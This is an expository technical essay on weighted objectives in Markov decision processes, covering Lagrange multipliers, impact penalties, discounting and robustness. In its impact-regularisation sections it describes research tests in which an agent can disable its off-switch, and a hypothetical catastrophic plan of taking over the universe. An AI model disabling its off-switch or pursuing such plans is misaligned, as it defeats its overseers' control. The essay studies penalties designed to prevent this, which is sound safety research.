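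Suppose the machine's owner uses η = 0.1 with b = 1 and has reached λ = 1.95. The best policy is fast with repair, which costs 2, so λ rises to 2.05. The best policy is then slow, which costs 0, so λ falls back to 1.95 and the cycle repeats. A smaller step keeps λ closer to 2, but the policy still switches between the two. Whenever the owner stops, the current policy is either fast with repair, which exceeds the limit, or slow, which produces only 4.

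The average over rounds is much better. Each update raises λ by at least η(C − b), so the average excess over K rounds is at most the total rise in λ divided by ηK. If λ stays bounded, this tends to zero. For output, let B be the largest possible size of C − b, and let V* be the best output within the limit. Squaring the update gives

new λ² ≤ old λ² + 2ηλ(C − b) + η²B².

The policy used at λ has output V = g(λ) + λ(C − b), which is at least V* + λ(C − b). Averaging both inequalities over many rounds, starting from λ = 0, shows that the average output is at least V* − ηB²/2. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound of this form for long-run averages. In the machine example the rounds alternate, so the averages are exactly 6 and 1.

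*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) therefore returns an average of all the policies found. To carry out this average, the user draws one of the policies at the start. The paper notes that without averaging, the method fails to converge on some examples. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues object that averaging is often impractical for policies with many learned parameters, because the user may have to store every version.

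*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) points out that λ converges under standard schedules of diminishing steps, while a fixed step leaves an error that stays bounded but does not vanish. Shrinking the steps does not solve the problem, however, because an owner who knows that λ* = 2 still has to choose among slow, fast with repair and all their mixtures, which tie at that weight.

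Engineers also try to damp the swings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) with a controller that reacts to the current violation, its rate of change and its accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that push the cost off target, and reports less oscillation in simulations. These controllers can correct a multiplier that reacts too slowly or overshoots, but they cannot remove a step from the staircase. A learner that always returns a deterministic best policy therefore still has a cost of 0 or 2.

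With other methods, the policy itself converges to a randomized one. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) changes the action probabilities gradually instead of solving for a best policy in each round, and proves that one such method converges to the constrained optimum at a linear rate. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds a small bonus for randomness, which makes the dual function smooth. For the variant with one policy update per round, the paper's bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁷ in the error ε, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 128.

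### Using the multiplier as memory

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and make it part of the policy. In their example, an agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

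No pair of weights makes this policy the only optimal one. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ in the regions. If both weights are below 1, it returns to base as often as it can. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays in the region with that weight forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal.

They conclude that constraints can specify tasks that weighted rewards cannot. This is true if the designer has to accept whatever optimal policy a solver returns. But they also prove that every solution of the constrained problem is among the optimal policies at the best multipliers, so how far the multipliers narrow the choice depends on how many policies tie there. In the monitoring example, all policies tie, so the multipliers don't narrow the choice at all. For the machine, the policies that tie at λ = 2 differ only in how likely they are to choose slow or fast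 in Good, and the spending limit determines that probability.

State augmentation treats the multiplier, or weight, as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a good policy for every weight in a range. After deployment, it keeps updating the weight from the rewards it receives and follows the policy for the current weight. The weight records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. When the shortfall is large enough, the weight crosses a breakpoint and the agent's behaviour changes.

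On the machine, this can reproduce the round-robin policy. When the limit on the average cost is 0.5, the breakpoint is λ = 1. Suppose λ starts at 0.97 and is updated every two periods with η = 0.1. The machine first runs fast and then undergoes repair, at an average cost of 1, so λ rises to 1.02. It then runs slow for two periods at no cost, and λ returns to 0.97.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by a positive margin, and that the rewards in each round are an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. Short rounds can violate the second assumption, so they also give a version of the theorem that instead requires a suitable choice of round length.

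In a larger test, the agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. On the simple example, a standard method that updates the policy and the multiplier together took about 8,000 rounds to change its behaviour after the multiplier crossed 1, because it had to relearn the other policy. An agent that has already learned a policy for each weight can switch at once, so its temporary shortfalls are smaller.

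*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) uses state augmentation to control mobile networks, where changing what is active has a cost and each choice must stay in place for a minimum time. A model should include such switching costs, because a policy that looks optimal without them may switch too often.

### Several limits at once

With several limits, there is one multiplier for each, and the envelope becomes a surface with flat faces. Sun and Pappas search this surface to schedule sensors, with one limit on total transmissions and another for each of the K sensors. They minimise costs, so their dual problem is to maximise over the multipliers. At each set of multipliers, they solve an ordinary Markov decision process and raise the multipliers of the limits that its solution exceeds.

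They first bound the region to search, using a policy that stays strictly below every limit. The same argument works for one limit. If a policy σ costs b − s, with s > 0, then g(λ) ≥ V(σ) + λs, so λ* is at most (V* − V(σ))/s. For the machine with b = 1, slow gives a bound of (6 − 4)/1 = 2, which equals the multiplier. An owner who does not yet know V* can use the unconstrained output of 9 instead and search from 0 to 5.

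In their test, with three sources and two sensors, the overall limit of 0.5 fell between two steps of the staircase, so the optimal scheduler had to randomise. The duality gap shrank from 3.7% after 40 rounds to 0.05% after 200, much faster than their general guarantee, which would only slightly more than halve over the same range. They recover a policy by solving a small linear program for the best mixture of the policies found during these rounds.

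Sun and Pappas also show that one of the K + 1 multipliers is redundant. Only one sensor can transmit at a time, so the total number of transmissions is the sum over the sensors, and the optimal schedule depends only on the sum of each sensor's own multiplier and the overall multiplier. When they raised the first sensor's limit past 0.2, its own multiplier fell from 3.86 to 0 and the overall multiplier rose from 0 to 3.86, so their sum stayed the same. An optimal scheduler therefore needs to mix at most K + 1 deterministic policies, rather than the K + 2 that the number of limits would suggest.

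## Choosing the strength of an impact penalty

To limit the impact of an agent that might damage its surroundings, a designer has to know how much impact is tolerable, which can be as hard to specify as the weight itself. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) took up this problem in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (February 2020), the source of the form V − C/R, with R = 1/λ. V is a plan's utility and C is its impact, a measure of how much it changes the world. The agent chooses from a finite set of plans, which in a Markov decision process are the deterministic policies. It does nothing useful if R is too small, but if R is too large, it may choose a plan that scores well on the stated utility and is catastrophic for the people around it.

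Turner proposes starting with a small R and raising it until the agent does its job. This is safe only if acceptable plans become optimal well before catastrophic ones, and his theorems give conditions under which they do.

### An example of an impact measure

Designers penalise impact because they cannot list everything an agent should leave alone. Turner wants a measure that is easy to specify and that gives catastrophic plans a high impact and reasonable plans a low one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose one called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which may be random. For each of them, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted return the agent could still earn under that reward after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares a with doing nothing:

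c(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing), with the sums over all auxiliary rewards.

Smashing a vase lowers the best achievable return under every reward that involves the vase. Random rewards can be enough because an irreversible change tends to affect many goals at once, probably including the one the designer meant to specify. The penalty uses an absolute value, so it also counts gains. This matters because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue most goals.

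Because the values Qᵢ do not depend on λ, the penalty is an ordinary cost with discounted sum C, so the earlier results on value lines and breakpoints apply unchanged.

### When one plan overtakes another

As R rises, the optimal plan changes from one with the lowest impact to one with the highest utility. As with λ, each plan that is optimal for some value of R is optimal on a single interval of R.

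Suppose plan b has more utility than plan a and at least as much impact. Then b scores higher when V(b) − C(b)/R > V(a) − C(a)/R, which rearranges to

R > (C(b) − C(a)) / (V(b) − V(a)).

So b overtakes a when R reaches the ratio of extra impact to extra utility. If we treat the machine's cost as impact, the ratios starting from slow are 2/4 = 1/2 for fast with repair, 3/5 for fast with run and 1/1 = 1 for medium. The agent therefore switches to fast with repair at R = 1/2. From there, fast with run adds 1 unit of output and 1 unit of impact, so the next switch is at R = 1 rather than at R = 3/5.

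Turner proves that the remaining trades always get worse in this way. For plans a, b and c in order of increasing utility, the ratio for going from a to c is an average of the ratios for a to b and b to c, weighted by the gains in utility. If b overtakes a before c does, the ratio for a to b is below this average, so the ratio for b to c must be above it.

He illustrates this with odd jobs, where hours count as impact. Mowing a lawn earns 20 dollars in one hour, and a newspaper round earns 45 dollars in four. Someone who values an hour at 10 dollars should mow the lawn, even though the round pays an average of 11.25 dollars an hour. The round's three extra hours bring in only 25 dollars more, or about 8.33 dollars an hour.

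### Penalty or hard limit

The designer could instead forbid any plan with an impact above R and let the agent maximise utility among the rest. If two permitted plans tie, Turner has the agent take the one with less impact. The two rules treat the machine's policies differently:

| Policy | Impact C | Utility V | Chosen under a hard limit of | Optimal under the penalty for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
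| slow | 0 | 4 | 0 to 1 | up to 1/2 |
| medium | 1 | 5 | 1 to 2 | never |
| fast with repair | 2 | 8 | 2 to 3 | 1/2 to 1 |
| fast with run | 3 | 9 | 3 or more | 1 or more |

Every plan that appears under the penalty also appears under the hard limit. If a plan is optimal on some interval of R, no other plan can have more utility without more impact, or equal utility with less impact, because such a plan would score higher at every R. A hard limit equal to the plan's impact therefore selects it. The converse is false, because Medium appears under the hard limit but not under the penalty.

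The hard limit and the penalty both select plans in order of increasing impact. So if the agent meets no catastrophe before a certain plan under the hard limit, it meets none before that plan under the penalty either.

The hard limit has to apply to each plan separately. If it applies only to expected impact and the agent can randomise, the agent may choose a catastrophic plan with some probability. Suppose doing nothing has no utility and no impact, an acceptable plan has utility 0.7 and impact 1, and a catastrophe has utility 1 and impact 10. With a limit of 2 on expected impact, the best policy chooses the catastrophe with probability 1/9 and the acceptable plan otherwise.

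### The buffer criterion

To find when each plan appears, a designer would normally have to work through all the plans in order. Turner first tries to bound the R at which a single plan appears, using only that plan's utility and impact and the next lower utility. This bound is nearly useless because, if utilities are 32-bit numbers, the next lower one may be only 10⁻⁷ away, and the plan might not appear until R is ten million times its impact.

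He gets a better bound by considering whole groups of plans. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let doing nothing have zero impact. The designer then needs four numbers:

- L and H, the utilities of the worst and best acceptable plans
- A, the largest impact of an acceptable plan, leaving out plans that another plan beats on both counts
- K, a lower bound on the impact of any catastrophe.

The best acceptable plan has at most A more impact than any plan with utility below L, and its utility is higher by more than H − L. It therefore scores higher than all such plans once R reaches A/(H − L), and from then on the agent chooses a plan with utility at least L.

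A catastrophe has to score at least as well as doing nothing. It can gain at most 1 in utility, and its penalty is at least K/R, so it cannot be optimal until R reaches K. Dividing the second bound by the first gives

buffer factor = (K/A)(H − L).

Turner calls the set of plans α-buffered if the lowest R at which a catastrophic plan appears is at least 1 + α times the lowest R at which an acceptable plan appears.

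A refined version compares the catastrophe with an acceptable plan instead of with doing nothing. The extra impact is then at least K − A and the extra utility at most 1 − L, so the factor becomes

(K/A − 1)(H − L) / (1 − L).

Applying these formulas to the post's examples and exercises gives:

| K/A | Utilities of acceptable plans | Version | Buffer factor | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a range of 0.3 | simple | 3 | 2 |
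| 10 | 0.4 to 0.7 | refined | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 to 0.7 | refined | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 7 | a range of 0.5 | simple | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The post gives α = 2 for the first case and 2.6 for the third, which match its definition of α. For the second case it reports "4.5-buffering", where 4.5 is the factor and not α. Its answer for the fourth case does not follow from the criterion, whether the number is read as α or as the factor.

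The criterion requires an available plan with utility H. Turner's theorem assumes only that at least one plan lies in the acceptable range, which is not enough. Suppose the range is 0.5 to 0.7, but the only plan in it has utility 0.5 and impact 1. Doing nothing has utility 0.49, and a catastrophe has utility 1 and impact 10. The simple formula gives a factor of 2. But the acceptable plan beats doing nothing only when R exceeds 1/0.01 = 100, while the catastrophe beats doing nothing when R exceeds 10/0.51, or about 19.6. As R rises, the agent therefore switches directly from doing nothing to the catastrophe.

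If a plan with utility H exists, the designer can compare the catastrophe with that plan and so replace 1 − L with 1 − H in the refined formula. In the second example, catastrophes then cannot appear before R = 30A, and the factor rises from 4.5 to 9.

A hard limit needs less information. It permits the best acceptable plan once the limit reaches A, and it permits no catastrophe until the limit reaches K, so its buffer factor is at least K/A, or 10 in this example. Turner prefers the penalty partly because it tends to move catastrophes to higher values of R. But it also moves the acceptable plans to higher values of R, so neither rule always has the larger buffer.

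### Plans of enormous utility

A reader of the post objected that some plan might have an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, perhaps by taking over the universe and doing something extremely valuable with it. The reader preferred a hard limit because no ordinary penalty would outweigh that utility. Turner replied that utility is bounded between 0 and 1.

With that bound, a plan of impact 10⁵⁰ can't be optimal until R reaches 10⁵⁰. But the bound alone does not make the buffer large. If the designer divided all utilities by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to fit them between 0 and 1, ordinary plans would differ by only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in utility. H − L would then be so small that K/A would have to exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Turner's reply therefore works when acceptable plans achieve a sizable fraction of the highest possible utility, as with a fixed reward for finishing a task. It fails if utility counts paperclips and a catastrophic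 plan makes vastly more of them.

### What the guarantee assumes

The criterion assumes that the impact measure ranks catastrophes correctly. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of its waste. One reaction may produce a small amount of toxic waste and another a larger amount of harmless waste. If the toxic reaction is also at least as productive, the harmless one is not optimal at any positive λ. The controller either shuts the plant down or runs the toxic reaction, which risks poisoning the surroundings.

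Doing nothing can also be catastrophic. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, but a measure that compares every action with inaction gives that crash an impact of zero, so K is zero and no buffer is possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that work on side effects uses inaction as a reference for measuring change, not for judging how well an agent performs. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which puts a constraint on harm to others ahead of the agent's own objective, notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Harm to someone else counts only if it affects those options.

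Even a good impact measure can miss delayed effects. In one test in *Conservative Agency*, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two periods. Under an auxiliary reward of 1 per period for staying on, disabling the switch in the first period is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing for one period and disabling it in the next is worth γ/(1 − γ), so a one-step comparison gives a difference of only 1. Compared with shutting down, the difference is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. An error of that size would eliminate a buffer based on K/A = 10.

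The designer also has to know K/A. Turner accepts that any estimate of this ratio will be informal, but argues that it at least concerns the right quantity.

The safe range of R is narrower if the agent optimises only approximately. With A = 1, K = 10, L = 0.4 and H = 0.7, exact optimisation guarantees an acceptable utility and no catastrophe for R between 3.3 and 30. If the agent may choose any plan within 0.1 of the best score, the guaranteed range shrinks to between 5 and 22.5. With an error of 0.3 or more, no value of R guarantees that the agent will avoid useless plans.

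Finally, the first R has to be safe. Turner ends his post with an exercise in which a team has proved that its plans are 1-buffered and intends to start at R = 1. The buffer is only a ratio, so 1 may not be small in the units of the impact measure. He suggests setting the first R to the impact of making one paperclip.

Because the buffer is a ratio, the designer should also multiply R at each step instead of adding to it. If each step multiplies R by less than the buffer factor, the search cannot skip the safe range. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ in fixed steps can take an agent directly from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the simple version of the example above, the safe values of λ are between 0.1 and 0.3. A search that starts at 1 and subtracts 0.5 each time tries 1, 0.5 and 0, which all fall outside that range, while halving reaches 0.25 on the third try.

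### What happened when experimenters varied the weight

The experiments in *Conservative Agency* used five small grid environments. In one of them, the shortest way to the goal pushes a crate into a corner from which the agent cannot retrieve it. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Turner and colleagues also recorded a penalty of 2 for pushing the crate into the corner, but the agent could not observe this penalty. With small values of λ, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. With λ above 1, it never reached the goal.

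The upper threshold follows from the formula because reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can earn no more auxiliary reward. The penalty for that step is then exactly 1, and the net reward is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues concluded that a designer could apparently start with a high λ and lower it until the agent became effective. An early post on the method, *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, had reported similar support for raising an impact budget step by step. One anomalous result, at a budget of 90, was an artefact of the learning process.

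If an impact measure is flawed, there may be no single weight that works for every task. In the off-switch test, the agent with the one-step comparison left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at those weights it would not reach the goal in the other environments. A version that compared longer stretches of inaction passed all five tests at λ = 0.67.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested an impact penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agents learned approximate policies, and λ rose gradually during training. In the task on which they tuned the method, an agent with a final λ of 0.1 earned 98% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused just over half of its side effects. At 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. These weights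 are not comparable with those from the grid experiments, because the SafeLife penalty was not divided by the same scaling term.

### Giving the weight a meaning

The original work describes λ only loosely, as the designer's belief about how far the stated reward might be wrong. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a weight from a model in which the agent does not yet know its true objective. In each period, the designer reveals it with probability p. Until then, the agent should maximise its expected reward minus

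p/(1 − p) × (loss of future ability compared with a baseline policy),

where future ability is the average, over the possible objectives, of the best return the agent could still achieve. If the designer expects to correct the agent after 10 periods on average, p = 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. If the expected wait is 100 periods, the weight is only 1/99, because the agent spends longer working towards the provisional objective.

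In a test of attainable utility preservation, the agent was given a new objective after 10 periods. Over 1,000 random objectives, the penalised agent did better than an ordinary one in 78% of cases in the crate environment, but in only 49% in an environment where the agent could bump into a person. The paper's theory does not derive attainable utility preservation, and the paper describes the choice of baseline, and of whether to penalise gains, as still "more of an art than a science".

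Later methods keep the linear form. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the expected outcome. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises the weight after each loss and lowers it otherwise to meet a target loss rate. This approach suits repeated small harms better than a single catastrophe.

In the 2022 model, p also changes the discount factor, from γ to (1 − p)γ. With γ = 0.996, an average wait of 10 periods (p = 0.1) lowers it to about 0.896. Changing p therefore changes every policy's V and C as well as the weight between them, so the total for a fixed policy is generally not linear in p/(1 − p).

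## Changes of model that bend or break the straight pieces

The straight pieces exist because a fixed policy's total is a straight line in the weight and one finite list of policies contains an optimal policy for every weight. Varying the discount factor, as the 2022 model of side effects does, turns the lines into curves but leaves the list finite. Some other changes to the model keep the lines straight but make the list infinite. If the model includes an opponent, the best total is no longer the highest of a set of lines.

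### Varying the discount factor

Fix λ at 1.5 and let γ vary instead. The equations for a policy's returns then contain γ in their coefficients, so each return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For the machine started in Good, the best totals are:

| Discount factor | Best policy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | fast with run | 4.5 |
| 1/3 to 5/7 | fast with repair | (4.5 − 1.5γ) / (1 − γ²) |
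| 5/7 to 1 | slow with repair | 2 / (1 − γ) |

The pieces are curved, but there are still finitely many of them, because there are finitely many deterministic policies to compare and two different ratios of polynomials can be equal at only finitely many values of γ.

However, a policy that drops out can now return. Suppose a project costs 1 now, pays 5 one period later and costs 6 the period after that. Its value is

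−1 + 5γ − 6γ² = −(1 − 2γ)(1 − 3γ),

which is positive only for γ between 1/3 and 1/2. Declining the project is therefore optimal at γ = 0.2 and at γ = 0.8, but not at γ = 0.4.

*Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg, 1985) finds the optimal policies for the whole range of γ with a parametric simplex method whose table holds polynomials instead of numbers. The method uses the interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ). At a very high interest rate only immediate rewards matter, so the method starts with the action that has the largest immediate reward in each state. It then lowers ρ to 0, switching actions in the same way as the sweep over λ.

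Finding the next breakpoint takes one division per action in that sweep, but here it requires searching for the root of a polynomial. Hordijk and colleagues use Sturm's theorem, which counts a polynomial's roots in an interval, and halve the interval until they have located the root to a chosen precision.

Howard's taxicab problem, which has three states and two actions in each, illustrates the procedure. The second action's immediate reward is lower than the first's by 5.25 in state 1, by 1 in state 2 and by 3 in state 3. The first action is optimal in every state up to γ = 0.14. The second then becomes optimal in state 2, followed by state 3 at γ = 0.52 and state 1 at γ = 0.79, so the states where it gives up the least immediate reward switch first.

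The last policy is Blackwell optimal, meaning it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. For the machine at λ = 1.5, this policy is slow with repair, which also has the best long-run average (2, compared with 1.5 for fast with repair).

The polynomials add a lot of computation. With n states, their degree can reach n, and updating one entry of the table takes on the order of n² operations. For Howard's car replacement problem, with 40 states, the table has 32,000 entries of degree up to 40.

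If γ is fixed and λ varies, the earlier results still hold, but the breakpoints depend on γ. The machine's optimal policy switches from run to repair at λ = 3(1 − γ)/(1 + γ) and from fast to slow at λ = (4 − 2γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 1/2 these breakpoints are 1 and 2, as before. As γ approaches 1, they approach 0 and 1, the breakpoints for long-run averages.

### Two discount factors at once

A planner may want to discount output and cost at different rates, for example because the cost is a lasting harm. Suppose the machine has no fast setting and starts in Good. Let the discount factor be 1/2 for output and 3/4 for cost, and let λ = 1/2.

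In period t, choosing medium instead of slow adds 0.5 × (1/2)ᵗ to the discounted output and 0.5 × (3/4)ᵗ to the discounted cost. It is worthwhile as long as

λ × (3/2)ᵗ < 1.

The effective weight on cost is therefore 0.5 in the first period, 0.75 in the second and 1.125 in the third. The best plan is to run medium for two periods and slow from then on, for a total of 4.3125. Running slow forever gives 4, and so does running medium forever or choosing between them with any fixed probability. Every policy that doesn't depend on the date gives at least 0.3125 less than the best plan.

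Feinberg and Shwartz prove in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) that such a loss can occur even with finitely many states and actions. They also show that, under weak conditions, deterministic policies that depend only on the state and the time step can come as close to the optimum as desired.

Each plan's total is still a straight line in λ, and the best total is still convex. But there are infinitely many plans of the form "medium for k periods, then slow", and each is optimal on its own interval. The breakpoints are 1, 2/3, 4/9, 8/27 and so on, accumulating at zero. Only finitely many lie above any positive weight, so a planner who knows that λ is at least 0.1 needs to consider only six breakpoints.

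Limits on discounted costs also change the form of the solution. According to *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, if at least one policy meets the limits, some optimal policy eventually becomes deterministic and stops depending on time. Before that it may randomise, but the total number of actions added by randomising is at most the number of limits. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost under a limit on another with a different discount factor.

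*Mixed Criteria*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, also considers sums of a discounted return and a long-run average. Such a sum may have no optimal policy. Suppose the machine's owner maximises discounted output, with γ = 1/2, minus λ times the long-run average cost. The policy fast with run has a discounted output of 9 but an average cost of 2. If the owner follows it for only n periods, then repairs once and runs slow from then on, the average cost is zero and the discounted output falls by only 4/2ⁿ. Waiting one more period before the repair always improves the total, so for any positive λ the total can approach 9 but never reach it.

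Even with a single discount factor, the best action can depend on the date if the decision-maker dislikes risk. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) gives an example in which the best policy that ignores the date scores about 21.4. A policy that starts with a different rule and later switches scores about 22.8, although the starting rule would score only about 15.6 if followed forever. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so uncertainty about them matters less, and how much risk it is best to accept changes with time.

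### Penalising the variance of the total

A common way to account for risk is to maximise the mean of the total reward minus λ times its variance. The variance is not an expected sum of per-period rewards, so the Bellman equation no longer applies directly.

Suppose a coin toss gives an investor 0 or 4, after which the investor may take one more unit or decline it. Always taking it gives a total of 1 or 5, with mean 3 and variance 4. Taking it only after a 0 gives 1 or 4, with mean 2.5 and variance 2.25. If the objective is the mean minus λ times the variance, the second policy is better when λ exceeds 2/7. The best action therefore depends on past rewards, even if the coin toss has no effect on the current state.

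Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, handle this by adding an auxiliary number y, which they call the pseudo mean. For a random total R, the variance is the smallest value of E[(R − y)²] over all y, reached when y is the mean. The problem is therefore to maximise

E[ R − λ(R − y)² ]

over both the policy and y. For a fixed y this is an ordinary finite-horizon problem, provided that the state also records the reward collected so far.

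They prove that, with λ fixed, the best total is made of finitely many quadratic pieces in y. Expanding the square shows why. For a fixed policy the expression equals

E[R] − λE[R²] + 2λyE[R] − λy².

The last term is the same for every policy, and the rest is a straight line in y, so the best total is the upper envelope of these lines minus λy².

The best total, mean minus λ times variance, still has straight pieces as a function of λ. Each policy's total is a line in λ, and Xia and Yu show that some deterministic policy is optimal, although it may depend on the history. With a finite horizon there are finitely many such policies, though many more than need to be considered for an expected sum.

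When the score is the mean minus λ times the variance, tossing a coin to choose between options that tie at a breakpoint can now lower the score. Suppose one option gives a certain reward of 1 and the other is a bet that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. The bet has mean 2 and variance 4, so both options score 1 at λ = 1/4. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives mean 1.5 and variance 2.25, which scores 0.9375, because uncertainty about which option the coin selects adds to the variance.

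Xia and Yu alternate between setting y to the current policy's mean and finding the best policy for that y. Each round improves the score until the method stops, but it may stop at a local optimum. In the example, at λ = 0.3 the certain reward scores 1 and the bet 0.8. If the method starts from the bet, it sets y = 2, where the certain reward scores only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so it keeps the bet. In their experiments, the method found the global optimum for portfolio selection and queue control, but only local optima for inventory management.

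### An entropy bonus

Another change to the objective encourages randomising by adding τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ p log p, to each period's reward, where τ is positive. The optimal policy then assigns positive probability to every action, and these probabilities change smoothly with λ.

In the machine without a fast setting, slow and medium both lead back to Good, so only their one-period rewards differ. These are 2 for slow and 2.5 − 0.5λ for medium. The optimal probability of medium is given by the softmax rule,

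p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5(1 − λ)/τ)).

| Weight | Probability of medium without the bonus | With τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.007 |

The best total including the bonus is

2τ log( exp(2/τ) + exp((2.5 − 0.5λ)/τ) ),

where the factor of 2 is 1/(1 − γ). It is a smooth curve with no breakpoints. It remains convex because each randomised policy still has a straight value line, shifted upwards by its own bonus. But every weight now has a different optimal policy, so no finite list is enough.

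Medium has a discounted cost of 1 and slow has none, so the expected cost equals p. An owner with a cost limit of 0.25 can therefore meet it exactly by setting λ to about 1.22, whereas without the bonus the cost would jump from 1 to 0 at λ = 1. However, with the bonus the owner sometimes takes the worse action. Reducing τ makes this rarer but makes p fall more steeply as λ increases. When τ = 0.1, p falls from 90% to 10% between λ = 0.56 and 1.44, and when τ = 0.01, it does so between 0.956 and 1.044.

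An exercise in Grand-Clément's notes subtracts τ times the distance between the action probabilities and a uniform choice, which is equivalent to adding the entropy bonus, up to a constant. With m actions per state, this lowers the optimal total by at most τ log(m)/(1 − γ), or about 0.14 here for τ = 0.1.

### Uncertain rewards

So far the decision-maker has known the rewards and transition probabilities. Xu and Mannor consider a planner who has a best guess, the nominal model, and also a set of models that might be true. The planner wants a good return under the nominal model and a good return under the worst one. The two objectives are combined as

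w × nominal return + (1 − w) × worst-case return,

for every w from 0 to 1.

Suppose first that only the rewards are uncertain, and that each state has its own set of possible reward lists, bounded by linear constraints. Each policy is evaluated with the rewards that minimise its return. These worst-case rewards do not depend on w, so each policy's value is still a straight line in w and the best total is convex. Linear-programming duality replaces the minimisation with a maximisation over extra variables, which turns the whole problem into one linear program with w only in the objective. The parametric simplex method solves this program for all w. This works for finite horizons, discounted returns and, in unichain processes, long-run averages.

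The number of pieces remains finite, but the optimal policies may have to randomise. An example adapted from Grand-Clément has one state and two actions. In the nominal model the first action has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, but the true rewards may be the other way round. If the planner takes the first action with probability x, the expected reward per period is x in the nominal model and the smaller of x and 1 − x in the worst case. When the weight w on the nominal reward is below 1/2, the best choice is x = 1/2, and when w is above 1/2, it is x = 1. The best weighted sum per period is 1/2 on the first interval and w on the second.

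The example assumes that the planner never observes the rewards. If it can observe them and one of the two reward lists holds permanently, one trial is enough to learn which action yields a reward. At γ = 1/2, this raises the worst-case discounted return from 1 to 1.5.

Grand-Clément also shows that if the uncertain rewards of different states are linked, there may be no single policy that is optimal from every starting state. Randomising in one state can protect against a loss in another, but only if the process can visit that other state. Xu and Mannor avoid the problem by assuming that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others.

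The method was tested on a machine that wears through stages 1 to n. In each period the owner either replaces the machine, at a known cost, or runs it, which may wear it by one more stage. At stage n the owner must replace it. The nominal running cost at stage h is √(h − 1), and the true cost may be higher or lower by up to 2h/n.

The policy with the lowest nominal cost had a nominal cost of about 16.8 and a worst-case cost of about 29.3. For the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, these were about 18.8 and 25.7. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raised the nominal cost by about 12% and lowered the worst-case cost by about 12%. Other policies fell in between.

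In the test, the worst running cost is always the upper end of its interval, so the full method is not needed. Both objectives are then ordinary expected sums, and the planner adds (1 − w) × 2h/n to the nominal running cost at stage h. Duality is needed when the rewards of several actions in one state are linked, as in the example with one state and two actions.

Xu and Mannor then drew running costs at random 300 times for each policy, from a uniform distribution centred on the nominal costs. Policies that emphasised the nominal model had the lowest average cost, but they did worse on measures that give more weight to the most expensive runs. A risk-averse planner therefore had reason to choose a more cautious policy, even though the nominal model was exactly right on average.

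### Uncertain transitions

When transition probabilities are uncertain, the best policy may need to depend on earlier states as well as the current one. Xu and Mannor show this with a process that starts in state A or B with equal probability. From A, the nominal model leads to a final reward of 10, but the worst-case model leads to state D. State B leads to D in both models. In D, the safe action gives a reward of 5, while the risky action gives 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

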